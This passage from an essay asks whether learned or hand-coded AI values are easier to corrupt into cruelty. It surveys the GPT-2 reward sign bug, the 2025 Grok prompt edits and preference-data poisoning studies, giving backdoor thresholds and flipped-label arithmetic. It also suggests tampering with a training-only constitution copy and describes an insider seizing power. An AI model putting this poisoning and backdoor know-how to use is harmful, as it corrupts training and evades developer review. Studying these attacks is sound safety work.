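which pays the model for drifting away from English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The arithmetic that best fits the team's description is that the penalty's two reversals cancelled and left only the score reversed:

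−(r + β × log(π / ρ)) = −r − β × log(π / ρ).

The model was now learning to write fluent English that raters would score as low as possible. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggested a mechanism like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line, which would have let any rater who noticed the problem halt the run.

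No rater had to do anything wrong for this to happen. The hand-written code set the direction of training, and the ratings determined what training in that direction produced. People who fear value learning can cite the case as a small real example of the theoretical sign flip, because if the team had rewarded the model for the number of cheerful words, the same bug would have produced harmless text with few cheerful words. Vanderelst and Winfield's side can reply that the sign in the learned system was as easy to change as Walter's, since one careless edit reversed it.

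Both readings of the bug seem correct to me, because one is about how easy the system was to reverse and the other is about how bad the result was.

The KL penalty usually limits the effect of a corrupted reward, but here it kept the output fluent. Without it, the sabotaged model's output would have been too incoherent to be useful or harmful.

The damage is harder to undo in GPT-2 than in Walter. Walter returns to normal about a second after his line is restored, but correcting the 2019 code doesn't change a model that has already finished training on the reversed reward. The team would have to train another model.

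### Instructions in plain words

In today's chatbots, a closer equivalent of Walter's line is the system prompt, the written instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It is short and readable, and anyone with access can change it in minutes. But a trained model has to interpret a prompt, whereas a computer executes a line of code exactly. Two episodes in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, show how much this difference matters.

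On 14 May, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. One person had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that its review process for such changes "was circumvented", Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI didn't name the employee. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

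The next day Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be an unintended side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general.

The July episode was worse. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people, Grok named Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI removed the instruction that day.

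xAI's own account put the blame elsewhere. The company said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its engineers tested parts of the prompt separately and singled out three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever hatred was already in a thread.

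On that account, nobody chose the instructions that week, although somebody had written them earlier. The accident also doesn't explain xAI's later change to the prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that on 15 July, a week after the scandal, xAI went back to an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler. They loosened Grok's restraint, and the hateful content came from what the model had learned in training and from users baiting it. As with GPT-2, a few hand-written words redirected a large amount of learned material. Unlike reversing a sign, though, rewording a prompt often has unpredictable results.

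The New York Times measured this by asking Grok 41 political questions under xAI's successive prompts. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, they had moved to the left, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) includes a 12 July post in which Musk complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. So even the company's owner couldn't get the values he wanted by rewriting the instructions.

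### Documents that shape the labels

A system prompt acts on a model after training. Developers also use written principles during training, where a few words can have a more lasting effect.

The simplest version replaces the human rater with another AI model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) prints the instructions for such a judge. The judge reads a conversation and two possible answers, then replies only "A" or "B" to indicate which answer better fits a stated principle, however good the other might be in different respects. The template has a blank for the principle, so the same few words govern every label. If the dismissed technician from the rehabilitation centre could change those words, he would not need to forge thousands of rating sheets, because a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would produce the ratings he wanted.

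Here someone writes the values down, as in a care robot's rule file, but the final model learns them from preference pairs in the ordinary way. This is therefore neither hand-coding nor learning from people in the usual sense.

Anthropic's earlier constitution for its chatbot Claude was a list of separate principles. The current one, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), also explains the reasons behind the values, and its listed authors include several Claude models. Claude uses the text to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions of the model on the results. The company calls the constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, so all other training should agree with it.

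That makes the constitution a tempting target. A malicious change could spread into conversations, answers and rankings, and from there into the next model, which would help produce the training data for the one after. Nobody has reported such a case. A change to the constitution Anthropic publishes would be hard to hide, because many people read it. A saboteur would do better to alter only the copy used in training, since people outside the company can't check that Claude trained on the published text.

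OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, works less directly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target to train towards and test against, written mainly for people. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI last revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, changing how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. Changing the Spec involves many more people than the Grok edit, which one xAI employee made at three in the morning. The Spec also promises that OpenAI will never deliberately use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, which would rule out edits like Grok's, but this safeguard depends on the company keeping its word.

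Corrupting the document that sets out a model's principles would change a great many training labels, but it wouldn't guarantee what the model learned from them. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match the Spec: training lags behind new versions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic warns of a similar gap between its constitution and Claude's behaviour. These problems hinder honest developers, but a saboteur would run into them too.

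### The price of a single edit

In each of these cases, a small change made by an insider or a company had a large effect. Vanderelst and Winfield owned their code. The bug at OpenAI came from the team's own reorganisation, and the person who changed Grok's prompt in May worked for xAI. An outsider would have to steal a password or break in to make such a change. A hostile rater needs no such access, since the developer asks for their judgments, but each judgment has little effect among thousands of others.

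Whether hand-coded values are just as easy to corrupt depends on what access the attacker has. If the technician still has his password, the hand-coded robot is easier to corrupt, because he can change it in a minute without a training run and see at once whether the change worked. If he has lost his password but can still fill in rating sheets, he can reach only the learned robot. A code review can catch a changed sign, which gives the hand-coded robot's owners an advantage as long as nobody bypasses the review, as somebody did at xAI.

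### Cruelty in an open world

Walter's designers could reverse its values with a minus sign because they had already reduced the player's interests to one number, her distance from a spot on the floor. They didn't have to work out what losing meant to her. Walter had only five actions to consider, and the "human" player was a robot that went wherever Walter pointed.

Real care robots offer a saboteur something similar on a larger scale. He can use a list of safeguards to find ways to hurt someone. The technician wouldn't need a theory of suffering to delete the low-glucose clause from De Sanctis and colleagues' rules, because the experts who wrote it had already identified the patient's weak point.

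But the sabotaged robot would do harm only in the situation that the clause covered. If the patient kept biscuits in a drawer, the robot would let her eat them, whereas a cruel carer would take them away. If she then asked a visitor for juice, the carer would find an excuse to send the visitor home. To make a hand-coded robot do the same, the technician would need one rule for biscuits, another for visitors and another for whatever she tried next. Otherwise he would need a general measure of her suffering, which he was hoping to avoid.

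A malicious technician has one advantage over an honest programmer: he needs his robot to cause only one kind of suffering, whereas a kind robot has to avoid every kind. He could ignore humiliation and loneliness and tell the robot to maximise activity in the nerves that carry pain. That might be enough for a weak robot with few options, but a powerful one would look for the easiest way to get a high score. It might grow nerve tissue in dishes and keep it firing without anyone feeling anything. The technician would then have to specify that the nerves must belong to a person, that she must be awake, and that the signals must reach whatever part of her does the feeling. Specifying this correctly would require him to work on problems in the philosophy of mind, and any mistake could spare his victims.

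Ziegler and colleagues turned to human ratings partly because hand-written rewards are poor proxies for what programmers want. Similarly, Anthropic prefers explanations to rigid rules because rules can produce bad results in situations nobody foresaw. A malicious programmer would face both problems too.

The attacker could still take the shortcut from the previous section and leave the meaning of suffering to a language model. The Grok episodes suggest that this could produce a lot of cruel text, though they also show how hard it can be to predict what a model will do from a few sentences of instructions. But an attacker who does this has effectively given up hand-coding, because he writes one sentence and the model supplies the rest from what it has learned. Vanderelst and Winfield themselves say that doing harm effectively requires knowledge of people's weaknesses, preferences, desires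 and emotions. A programmer can type in that knowledge for a shell game with two spots on the floor, but nobody has managed to do so for a person's whole life, and the systems that come closest learned it from people.

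## The view that the choice of design matters little

The dismissed technician has a grudge and perhaps an old password, but his colleagues might notice what he is doing. If the head of the company that makes the robots wanted them to hurt people, she could hire the raters and write their instructions, or she could write the robots' rules herself. She would approve the safety checks either way, so the choice between a learned robot and a hand-coded one would be a matter of convenience for her.

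One reason to think the choice of design matters little is that whoever controls development decides the values, whatever the method. Another, which doesn't depend on who is in charge, is that lasting, powerful cruelty is such a specific outcome that neither design is likely to produce it. Someone can accept both arguments, but the first implies that the danger lies in the people who control development, and the second that there may not be much danger.

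### Whoever controls development

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, defines the alignment problem as the technical task of building an AI that tries to do what its designers want. He adds that solving it wouldn't be enough to make AI beneficial, because a system aligned with malicious designers might be extremely harmful. His definition doesn't depend on how the AI is built. He counts a system as having a goal if describing it that way helps people predict what it will do, so a chess program has goals whether its aims were written into the code or it learned from rewards. In both cases, somebody chose the aims or the rewards.

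Solving the alignment problem would also change how long the danger lasts. The risk of losing control of a powerful AI should fall once somebody works out how to direct it. But an AI that reliably obeys its operators is dangerous for as long as it exists, because a decent operator may change or hand over to a worse one. If the chance of a malicious operator taking over were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Laws about who may use the system help only while somebody can enforce them, and an AI that obeyed a president regardless of the constitution could prevent that, as an army could.

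Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, applies this worry to systems that combine written values with learning. A language agent uses a language model to think and keeps its beliefs, desires and plans in text files. Its operator can give it a goal in a sentence and read its reasoning afterwards. Supporters like the design because it should make alignment easy. Yum replies that making it easier to give an AI the goals people intend also makes it easier to give it harmful ones, so more people will build harmful systems. He concludes that language agents will probably do more harm than good.

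Yum doubts that access to these systems could be limited to responsible people, because hackers often steal or alter software while it is still in development, and some insiders already have access. A malicious person can also behave well until he gets clearance. Yum also doesn't expect built-in refusals to hold, since users keep finding ways around them and an attacker with access to the system could weaken them. Even readable reasoning could help the wrong person, because the technician could read in plain words how his robot planned to treat the patient and check that it had understood him.

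In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini, one of the two philosophers who proposed the language-agent strategy, objects to Yum's conclusion that the strategy would do more harm than good. He argues that better surveillance and cancer detection, which Yum counts among the effects of well-aligned AI, will probably arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment. He adds that Yum's list of bad outcomes omits the one that alignment is supposed to prevent, in which a capable AI pursues goals that nobody intended. Yum argued that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, for example by mistranslating a name, but Kirk-Giannini points out that people who fear a catastrophe have much more capable systems in mind.

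He seems right about the overall balance, but he accepts that there may be difficult trade-offs between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. Yum's argument is also weaker support for the idea that design is irrelevant than it first appears. If a design lets people who can't program instil whatever values they like, many more people can do what only the head of the company could do before.

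### How common malevolent people are

How worrying this is depends on how often the people in charge would want to use an AI cruelly. Psychologists have measured several related traits, but rarely cruelty itself.

Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and guilt with manipulative or antisocial behaviour. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples from Western countries, covering 11,497 adults, and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopathic, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.9. In samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, the figure was 12.9 per cent. With a stricter checklist, which critics say gives too much weight to criminal behaviour, the overall estimate was 1.2 per cent. Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder also depend on the definition. Trull and colleagues (2010) found it in 6.2 per cent of 43,093 American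 adults when at least one symptom had to cause social or occupational problems, but the figure falls to 1 per cent if every symptom must cause distress or impairment.

Neither condition is cruelty in the sense used here. A psychopath may hurt people because he doesn't care about them, without wanting them to suffer. Moshagen and colleagues have come closer to measuring cruelty in their work on the Dark Factor, their name for a general tendency behind such traits. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered their sixteen-item survey. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked would get two.

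Each of these figures comes from a single item on a scale that measures something broader, so they don't show how many people are sadists. A respondent who wants "some people" to suffer may be thinking of a man who murdered her sister. Some people also answer carelessly or as a joke, which inflates the figures for rare attitudes. But people tend to hide such traits, especially when a job depends on it, and no existing test can stop a clever person from doing so.

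There is less evidence about people in power. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a six-question self-report measure of the Dark Factor, which uses a five-point scale. Ambition, charm and a lack of scruples may help someone rise, but impulsiveness and a habit of making enemies may hinder them. How common these traits are among AI developers and raters is unknown.

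Even a low rate of malevolent traits could matter in a large organisation. About 3 per cent of people who took the Dark Factor survey online averaged at least 4 out of 5, though people who choose to take it may not be typical. Suppose that 3 per cent of developers would score that high, and that 20 developers can each alter a training run. If their scores are independent, the chance that at least one of them would score that high is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. Very few such people would try to build a cruel AI, but a company can't rule it out just because most of its staff are decent. If control is the main problem, background checks, protection for whistleblowers and rules that stop anyone from changing a model alone should do more good than choosing one design over the other.

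### A very small target

Arguing for the separation principle, Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that an outcome worse than extinction is "a much smaller target" than extinction itself. He took that as a reason to stay well away from such an outcome, but if the target is small enough, developers may be unlikely to hit it with either design.

Counting bits, the yes-or-no choices needed to pick out a goal, makes the argument more precise. With n bits, a developer can pick one possibility out of 2ⁿ. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world that people would love. A hell based on the same description would take 1,001, because one extra bit is enough to reverse the goal. A developer who can control only 50 bits of an AI's goal will build neither, and the AI will probably kill everyone in pursuit of something else. A developer who can control all 1,001 could build either. On this account, a cruel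 AI is very unlikely until the tools are good enough to build a kind one, and after that the outcome depends on who has the tools.

In this argument, the AI's goal is a random draw except for the bits that the developer controls. That doesn't fit a model trained on human text, which has already learned what torture is. If such a model had a million concepts, specifying one would take only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Getting the model to pursue that concept in every situation might still be very hard. But someone trying to make a language model cruel starts much closer to that goal than someone writing a program from scratch, so the choice of design does matter here.

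### Spite and punishment in people

Humans are another source of evidence about how easily cruelty arises. If evolution and upbringing seldom produce a person who wants everyone to suffer, AI training may seldom produce such an AI by accident.

In Joy-of-Destruction experiments, participants can destroy other people's money without gaining any themselves. Jeon and Mago (2026) reviewed these experiments in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* and found that people often destroy money even when it costs them something. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* likewise describes acts that harm both parties as rare in animals but "surprisingly common in humans".

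There is better evidence that people's spite depends on the circumstances. A meta-analysis in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* found that the price of destruction affected how often people chose it. People also treated outsiders worse and were more destructive when they interacted only once. Someone with a strong, unconditional wish for others to suffer should care much less about the price or who the victim is.

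*Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* reports the result that is hardest to explain away. Participants could repeatedly harm anonymous strangers at no cost to themselves, without the victims knowing the harm was deliberate. Most people behaved consistently across rounds, and their choices tended towards the extremes. Those at the harmful end had no obvious reason to dislike their victims. Still, making a stranger lose out in a laboratory game is much less extreme than wanting him tortured, and these experiments can't show how many people would want that.

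The wish to punish is easier to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines retributivism as valuing harm to wrongdoers for its own sake, so a parent who punishes a child only to prevent further bad behaviour isn't retributive. In a large German survey in 2021, about 12 per cent of people agreed to some degree that they take revenge when seriously wronged. In a small trial survey, 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Thomas Aquinas taught that the blessed in heaven would rejoice in the punishment of the wicked.

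Retributive values considerably widen the range of values that could make an AI cruel, because the AI wouldn't need to want the opposite of everything people value. It could be kind to most people and still believe that the wicked deserve to suffer forever, and a fanatic could teach it to count everyone outside his religion or party as wicked. Its makers might see this as justice and resist any attempt to change it.

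An AI system could end up with cruel values whether it learns its values or has them written in by programmers. A learning system could pick them up without sabotage, from honest raters who think criminals deserve pain. A programmer could write them down, as lawmakers have done with criminal penalties for thousands of years, although the programmer would still have to define suffering well enough for a machine to inflict it. This supports the claim that the choice of design matters little, but it also makes cruelty seem more likely under either design.

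### The chain from a corrupted model to the worst outcomes

A worse-than-extinction outcome caused by deliberate corruption would require six things to happen.

| Link | What has to happen | Does the design matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants vast suffering, perhaps as punishment | Hardly |
| Access | That person reaches the data, ratings, rules or training run | Yes for outsiders, but little for whoever runs development |
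| Successful installation | The system comes to pursue suffering in new situations as well as familiar ones | Yes |
| Survival through later training | The goal remains after updates and safety training | Yes, because further training can change a learned goal, while a written one may stay until somebody edits it |
| Great power | The system, or the person using it, can overcome everyone else | Only if one design produces more capable systems |
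| No correction | Nobody who could stop it does so | Yes while people can still inspect and change the system, but little after that |

The probability of the whole chain is the product of six probabilities, one for each link, assuming the earlier links have held. If each were one in ten, the result would be one in a million, compared with one in 64 if each were one in two. Nobody has reliable figures for any of them, so the result depends heavily on guesses. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the worst outcomes of this kind as much less likely than human extinction.

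Treating the links as separate obstacles could make the total too small. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which a government agency builds the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. That person already has access, may decide what later training the system gets, and controls the machine that would defeat anyone who tried to intervene. Once the first link is in place for this insider, several of the others are nearly certain.

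Powerful people have tried to make their values permanent before. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god except Aten, and put up monuments with names that described them as lasting forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and people demolished many of the monuments. Akhenaten had no way to enforce his wishes after he died, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might.

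But a low total probability doesn't make the design unimportant. Suppose the chain has a one-in-a-million chance of completion with hand-coded values, and that learning makes successful installation ten times as likely while changing nothing else. The total rises to only one in 100,000, but for an outcome this bad, a tenfold increase would be a strong reason to prefer hand-coding. The small-target argument may show that both probabilities are low, but it doesn't show that they are equal. The argument about control applies best to people who already run development. It applies less well to an outsider who can reach only a few documents or rating sheets, and how much such a person can do depends on four questions of fact.

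1. **How much of the data must an attacker control?** If a small amount is enough, learning gives outsiders a way in that a locked rule file doesn't. If he needs most of it, only someone close to the developer is likely to succeed.
2. **Can raters supply that control?** People who fear value learning need hostile ratings to have a large effect despite honest colleagues, quality checks and the KL penalty. If those dilute or catch them, the people who choose the raters and write their instructions matter more.
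3. **What does cruel training yield?** It might produce real cruelty or only something that looks like it, such as nasty text or obedience. People who think the target is tiny expect real cruelty to be rare.
4. **Can anyone find the corruption and remove it?** A programmer can delete a bad rule once somebody spots it. If developers can't do something similar for a trained network, a single successful attack on a learned system could last much longer.

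## How much of the training data an attacker must control

The number of forged rating sheets the dismissed technician needs depends on whether he wants to change what the robot does with one cup of tea or how it treats people in general.

### The arithmetic of flipped labels

Suppose honest raters prefer the careful handover with probability p, and the technician swaps a randomly chosen share e of the labels on that kind of comparison. A label now favours the careful handover if it did so before and he left it alone, or if it favoured the careless one and he swapped it. The observed preference is therefore

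p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

The reward model's gap in scores settles where it predicts p', and running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards gives its size:

gap = ln(p' / (1 − p')).

If nine honest raters in ten prefer the careful handover, the numbers look like this:

| Share of labels flipped | Labels favouring the careful handover | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
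| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

The gap crosses zero at e = ½ for any p, because p' − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Below half, the technician weakens the preference for careful handovers without reversing it.

The attacker can do somewhat better by adding new labels himself and always voting for the careless handover. If his votes make up a share e of the total, the share of votes against the careless handover falls from p to p' = (1 − e)p, and the preference reverses once e passes 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is 44 per cent when honest raters split 90 to 10, but only 17 per cent when they split 60 to 40. He therefore needs a much larger share of the votes to reverse a preference on which honest raters mostly agree, such as not scalding a patient.

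These are shares of one kind of comparison, not of the whole dataset. Suppose the robot's makers have 100,000 labels, of which 200 concern hot drinks. Flipping 120 of those moves the gap to −0.32 but changes only 0.12 per cent of the data. To do the same for meals, baths, medicines and everything else, the technician would have to flip more than 50,000 labels.

The attack can work with 120 labels only if the reward model can treat hot drinks as an exception. A large neural network has enough capacity to learn such exceptions. If the model instead had a single weight for pain, training would pool the attacker's labels with thousands of honest ones about baths and bandages, and the weight would hardly change.

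An attacker can also avoid having to outnumber honest raters by planting a backdoor, which is trained behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's message. If no honest rater sees comparisons containing the phrase, the attacker supplies all of their labels, so e = 1 for those comparisons. He still has to provide enough examples for the model to learn that the phrase matters.

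### The reward model gives way first

The first detailed test of this came from two computer scientists at ETH Zurich. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one whenever a secret cue is present. They used about 42,500 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset and versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Then they checked how often the reward model scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. These are the results for the smaller reward model, along with what happened to the chatbots that trained on its scores:

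| Share of data poisoned | Harmless answer wins, no cue | Harmless answer wins, cue present | Final chatbot when it sees the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | Stays harmless |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | Stays harmless |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | Stays harmless |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Gives harmful answers |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Gives harmful answers more strongly |

Corrupting just 0.5 per cent of the training data, or 212 conversations, lowered the reward model's accuracy to 42.5 per cent when the cue was present. Corrupting 10 per cent lowered it to 27.2 per cent, which means the model chose the wrong response about as often as it had originally chosen the right one (73.1 per cent). On conversations with the cue, it had learned the reverse of what honest raters wanted, as though a sign had been flipped in the code. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations didn't fall, so a developer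 who ran only the usual test would have noticed nothing.

Corrupting the final chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. In the last stage of RLHF, the main model writes the answers that the reward model scores, so the attacker can neither choose nor mislabel them. The corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the main model writes one. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF is robust to bad labels because it has to work even when honest raters disagree, as they often do. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models were both corrupted when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, so size made no difference between them.

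In two variations, 3 per cent was enough. One restricted the poison to a single topic, murder. In the other, the main model went through the reinforcement-learning stage twice. Two passes at 3 per cent expose the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5 per cent, yet the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of exposures.

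The researchers think 5 per cent might be impractical for a real attacker. In a dataset this size, that is roughly 2,100 conversations, which one rater could judge in 35 hours at one a minute. A commercial developer may have far more data, spread over many raters. The experiment also helped the attacker by assuming that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages of training.

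Of all the poisoning experiments described here, this one came closest to installing cruelty. When asked whether to run over a person who was standing in front of the car and wouldn't move, both models with 10 per cent poisoning said yes if the cue was present and replied with only an ellipsis if it was absent. The test scored only the text of the answers, so it can't distinguish a compliant model from one whose goal was to hurt the pedestrian. The reward-model result supports people who fear value learning, because corrupting a very small share of the ratings reversed a preference. The chatbot result supports them less, because an attacker who needs one label in twenty must be either a busy rater in a small project or somebody with wider access.

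### Slants on a subject

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, needed to control less of the training data. They wanted a model to keep bringing up a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, and to speak of it either well or badly. They kept the existing labels unchanged and added new preference pairs: 3,500 to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (1 per cent) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 conversations with an assistant (4.6 per cent). In each of three rounds, the language model, FLAN-T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters, generated 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on those.

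The attack worked in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, tone and dataset. It counted as a success if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and reached at least 10 per cent of answers. Many combinations far exceeded that threshold. On the assistant dataset, all six subjects were mentioned favourably in at least 95 per cent of answers, whatever the user had asked about.

Making the model speak badly of something was harder than making it speak well. In five cases, hostile mentions never rose above about 3 per cent, and those of refugees reached only 1.9 per cent on the assistant dataset. The reward model's preferences before poisoning can't fully explain this. On the assistant dataset, an unpoisoned reward model preferred the hostile answers to the originals 14 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for the favourable ones. But on the Reddit data, where three of the five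 cases occurred, it slightly preferred the hostile versions.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also poisoned the worked examples that the main model learned from before reinforcement learning. This matters when comparing their 1 per cent with Rando and Tramèr's 5 per cent, although Rando and Tramèr poisoned that stage too and say that their attack works without it. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had an unpoisoned reward model rank the same answers, it seldom picked the slanted ones unless most of the answers were already slanted. The attack succeeded whenever the main model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3 per cent of its answers before reinforcement learning began. So an attacker who can corrupt only the ratings needs a model that already shows the desired behaviour occasionally. Most models mention Coca-Cola now and then, but a chatbot trained on polite examples seldom volunteers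 something sadistic, which leaves a corrupted reward with little to amplify.

This experiment favours the view that learning values is the riskier design, at least for narrow aims, because developers often train on public datasets and outsiders may be able to add to them. A lasting slant against refugees could certainly hurt people, but nothing in the experiment resembles a wish for anyone to suffer.

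In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 3 per cent of the preference data so that a cue would make the model name a company, a politician or a political issue. This time the models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. Larger models were no safer. Fu and colleagues describe the relation between the poisoned share and the effect as log-linear, meaning that it forms a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The effect also appeared with cues that weren't in the poisoned data.

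The results vary widely by model and target. With the cue present, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named the target 82 percentage points more often than its clean version did, averaged over four targets. The increase was less than one point for a 9-billion-parameter Yi model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it was 96 points when the target was Donald Trump and 4 when it was Tesla. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train, or how it will respond, can't count on the attack working. The minus sign in Vanderelst and Winfield's shell-game robot was a far more reliable method of sabotage.

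Fu and colleagues also poisoned 5 per cent of another dataset to make models less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient when given a cue. These attacks are closer to teaching cruelty because they targeted values rather than product names, but making a model dishonest on cue is still very different from making it cruel.

### Long answers, and an accidental side effect

Companies charge for chatbots by the length of the text, so an attacker could raise users' bills by poisoning a model to give longer answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an attack called RankPoison, which flipped 5 per cent of the labels in a dataset of 330,000 preference pairs about harmlessness. After the attack, the answers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 63, and 73 per cent were longer than the clean model's answer to the same prompt.

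The attack picks its labels by searching the whole dataset, which an ordinary rater can't do. For comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped 5 per cent at random among the pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer. Answers grew less, to 74 tokens, but the share that a separate model classified as harmful rose from 7.4 to 13.7 per cent. The more selective attack, which avoided pairs where raters' preference was strong, raised that share to 9.9 per cent.

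RankPoison was not meant to make the model harmful, but the labels recorded which answer was less harmful, so flipping some of them weakened the model's preference for less harmful answers, much as the gap in the first table falls from 2.20 to about 1.8 when e is 5 per cent. This is the only one of these experiments in which poison changed a model's general conduct without any cue. Harmful answers increased modestly, with no sign that causing harm had become the model's goal. This fits the arithmetic, in which a small share of flipped labels weakens a broad value without reversing it. Because RankPoison requires access to the full dataset, it mostly supports the view that the danger comes from people close to development.

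### The fewest labels that will do

In one experiment, an attack worked when the attacker controlled 5 per cent of the training data, but a cleverer attack might work with 1 per cent. Since 2025, several groups have tried to calculate the minimum share an attacker needs.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many preference pairs an attacker must add to bring the trained system close to a target policy, which specifies how the system should behave in every situation. The paper assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training and can add any pairs he likes.

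A single pair can do only so much. It pushes hard while the model disagrees with it and hardly at all once the model has come round. If x is the gap in scores that the pair teaches, its push towards the target is x / (1 + e^x) (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…), which never exceeds 0.278. For DPO this leads to a lower limit, which, leaving out a small tolerance and some rounding, is

pairs needed ≥ (λ / 0.278) × D² − n.

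Here n is the number of honest pairs, D is the distance in parameter space between the target and the model that training started from, and λ sets how strongly training resists moving away from that starting point. With λ = 1 and 1,000 honest pairs, the attacker needs at least 438 pairs if D is 20. If D is 10, the result is negative, so the formula gives no useful lower bound.

The squared distance is the important part of the formula. A robot that lets go of the cup half a second early is close to the original robot, while one that looks for ways to make people suffer is presumably far from it. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further away the target is, the more strongly DPO keeps the model near its starting point compared with RLHF. That gives a developer who fears a drastic change of character some reason to prefer DPO. But because of the minus n in the formula, the guarantee disappears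 for a large enough dataset unless the target is very far away.

For RLHF, they instead prove an upper bound on the number of pairs an attacker needs, and part of that bound grows in proportion to the amount of honest data. In the later paper *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) interpret this as a requirement that an attacker add pairs in proportion to the size of the dataset. But the theorem shows only that this many pairs is enough, and leaves open whether fewer would do.

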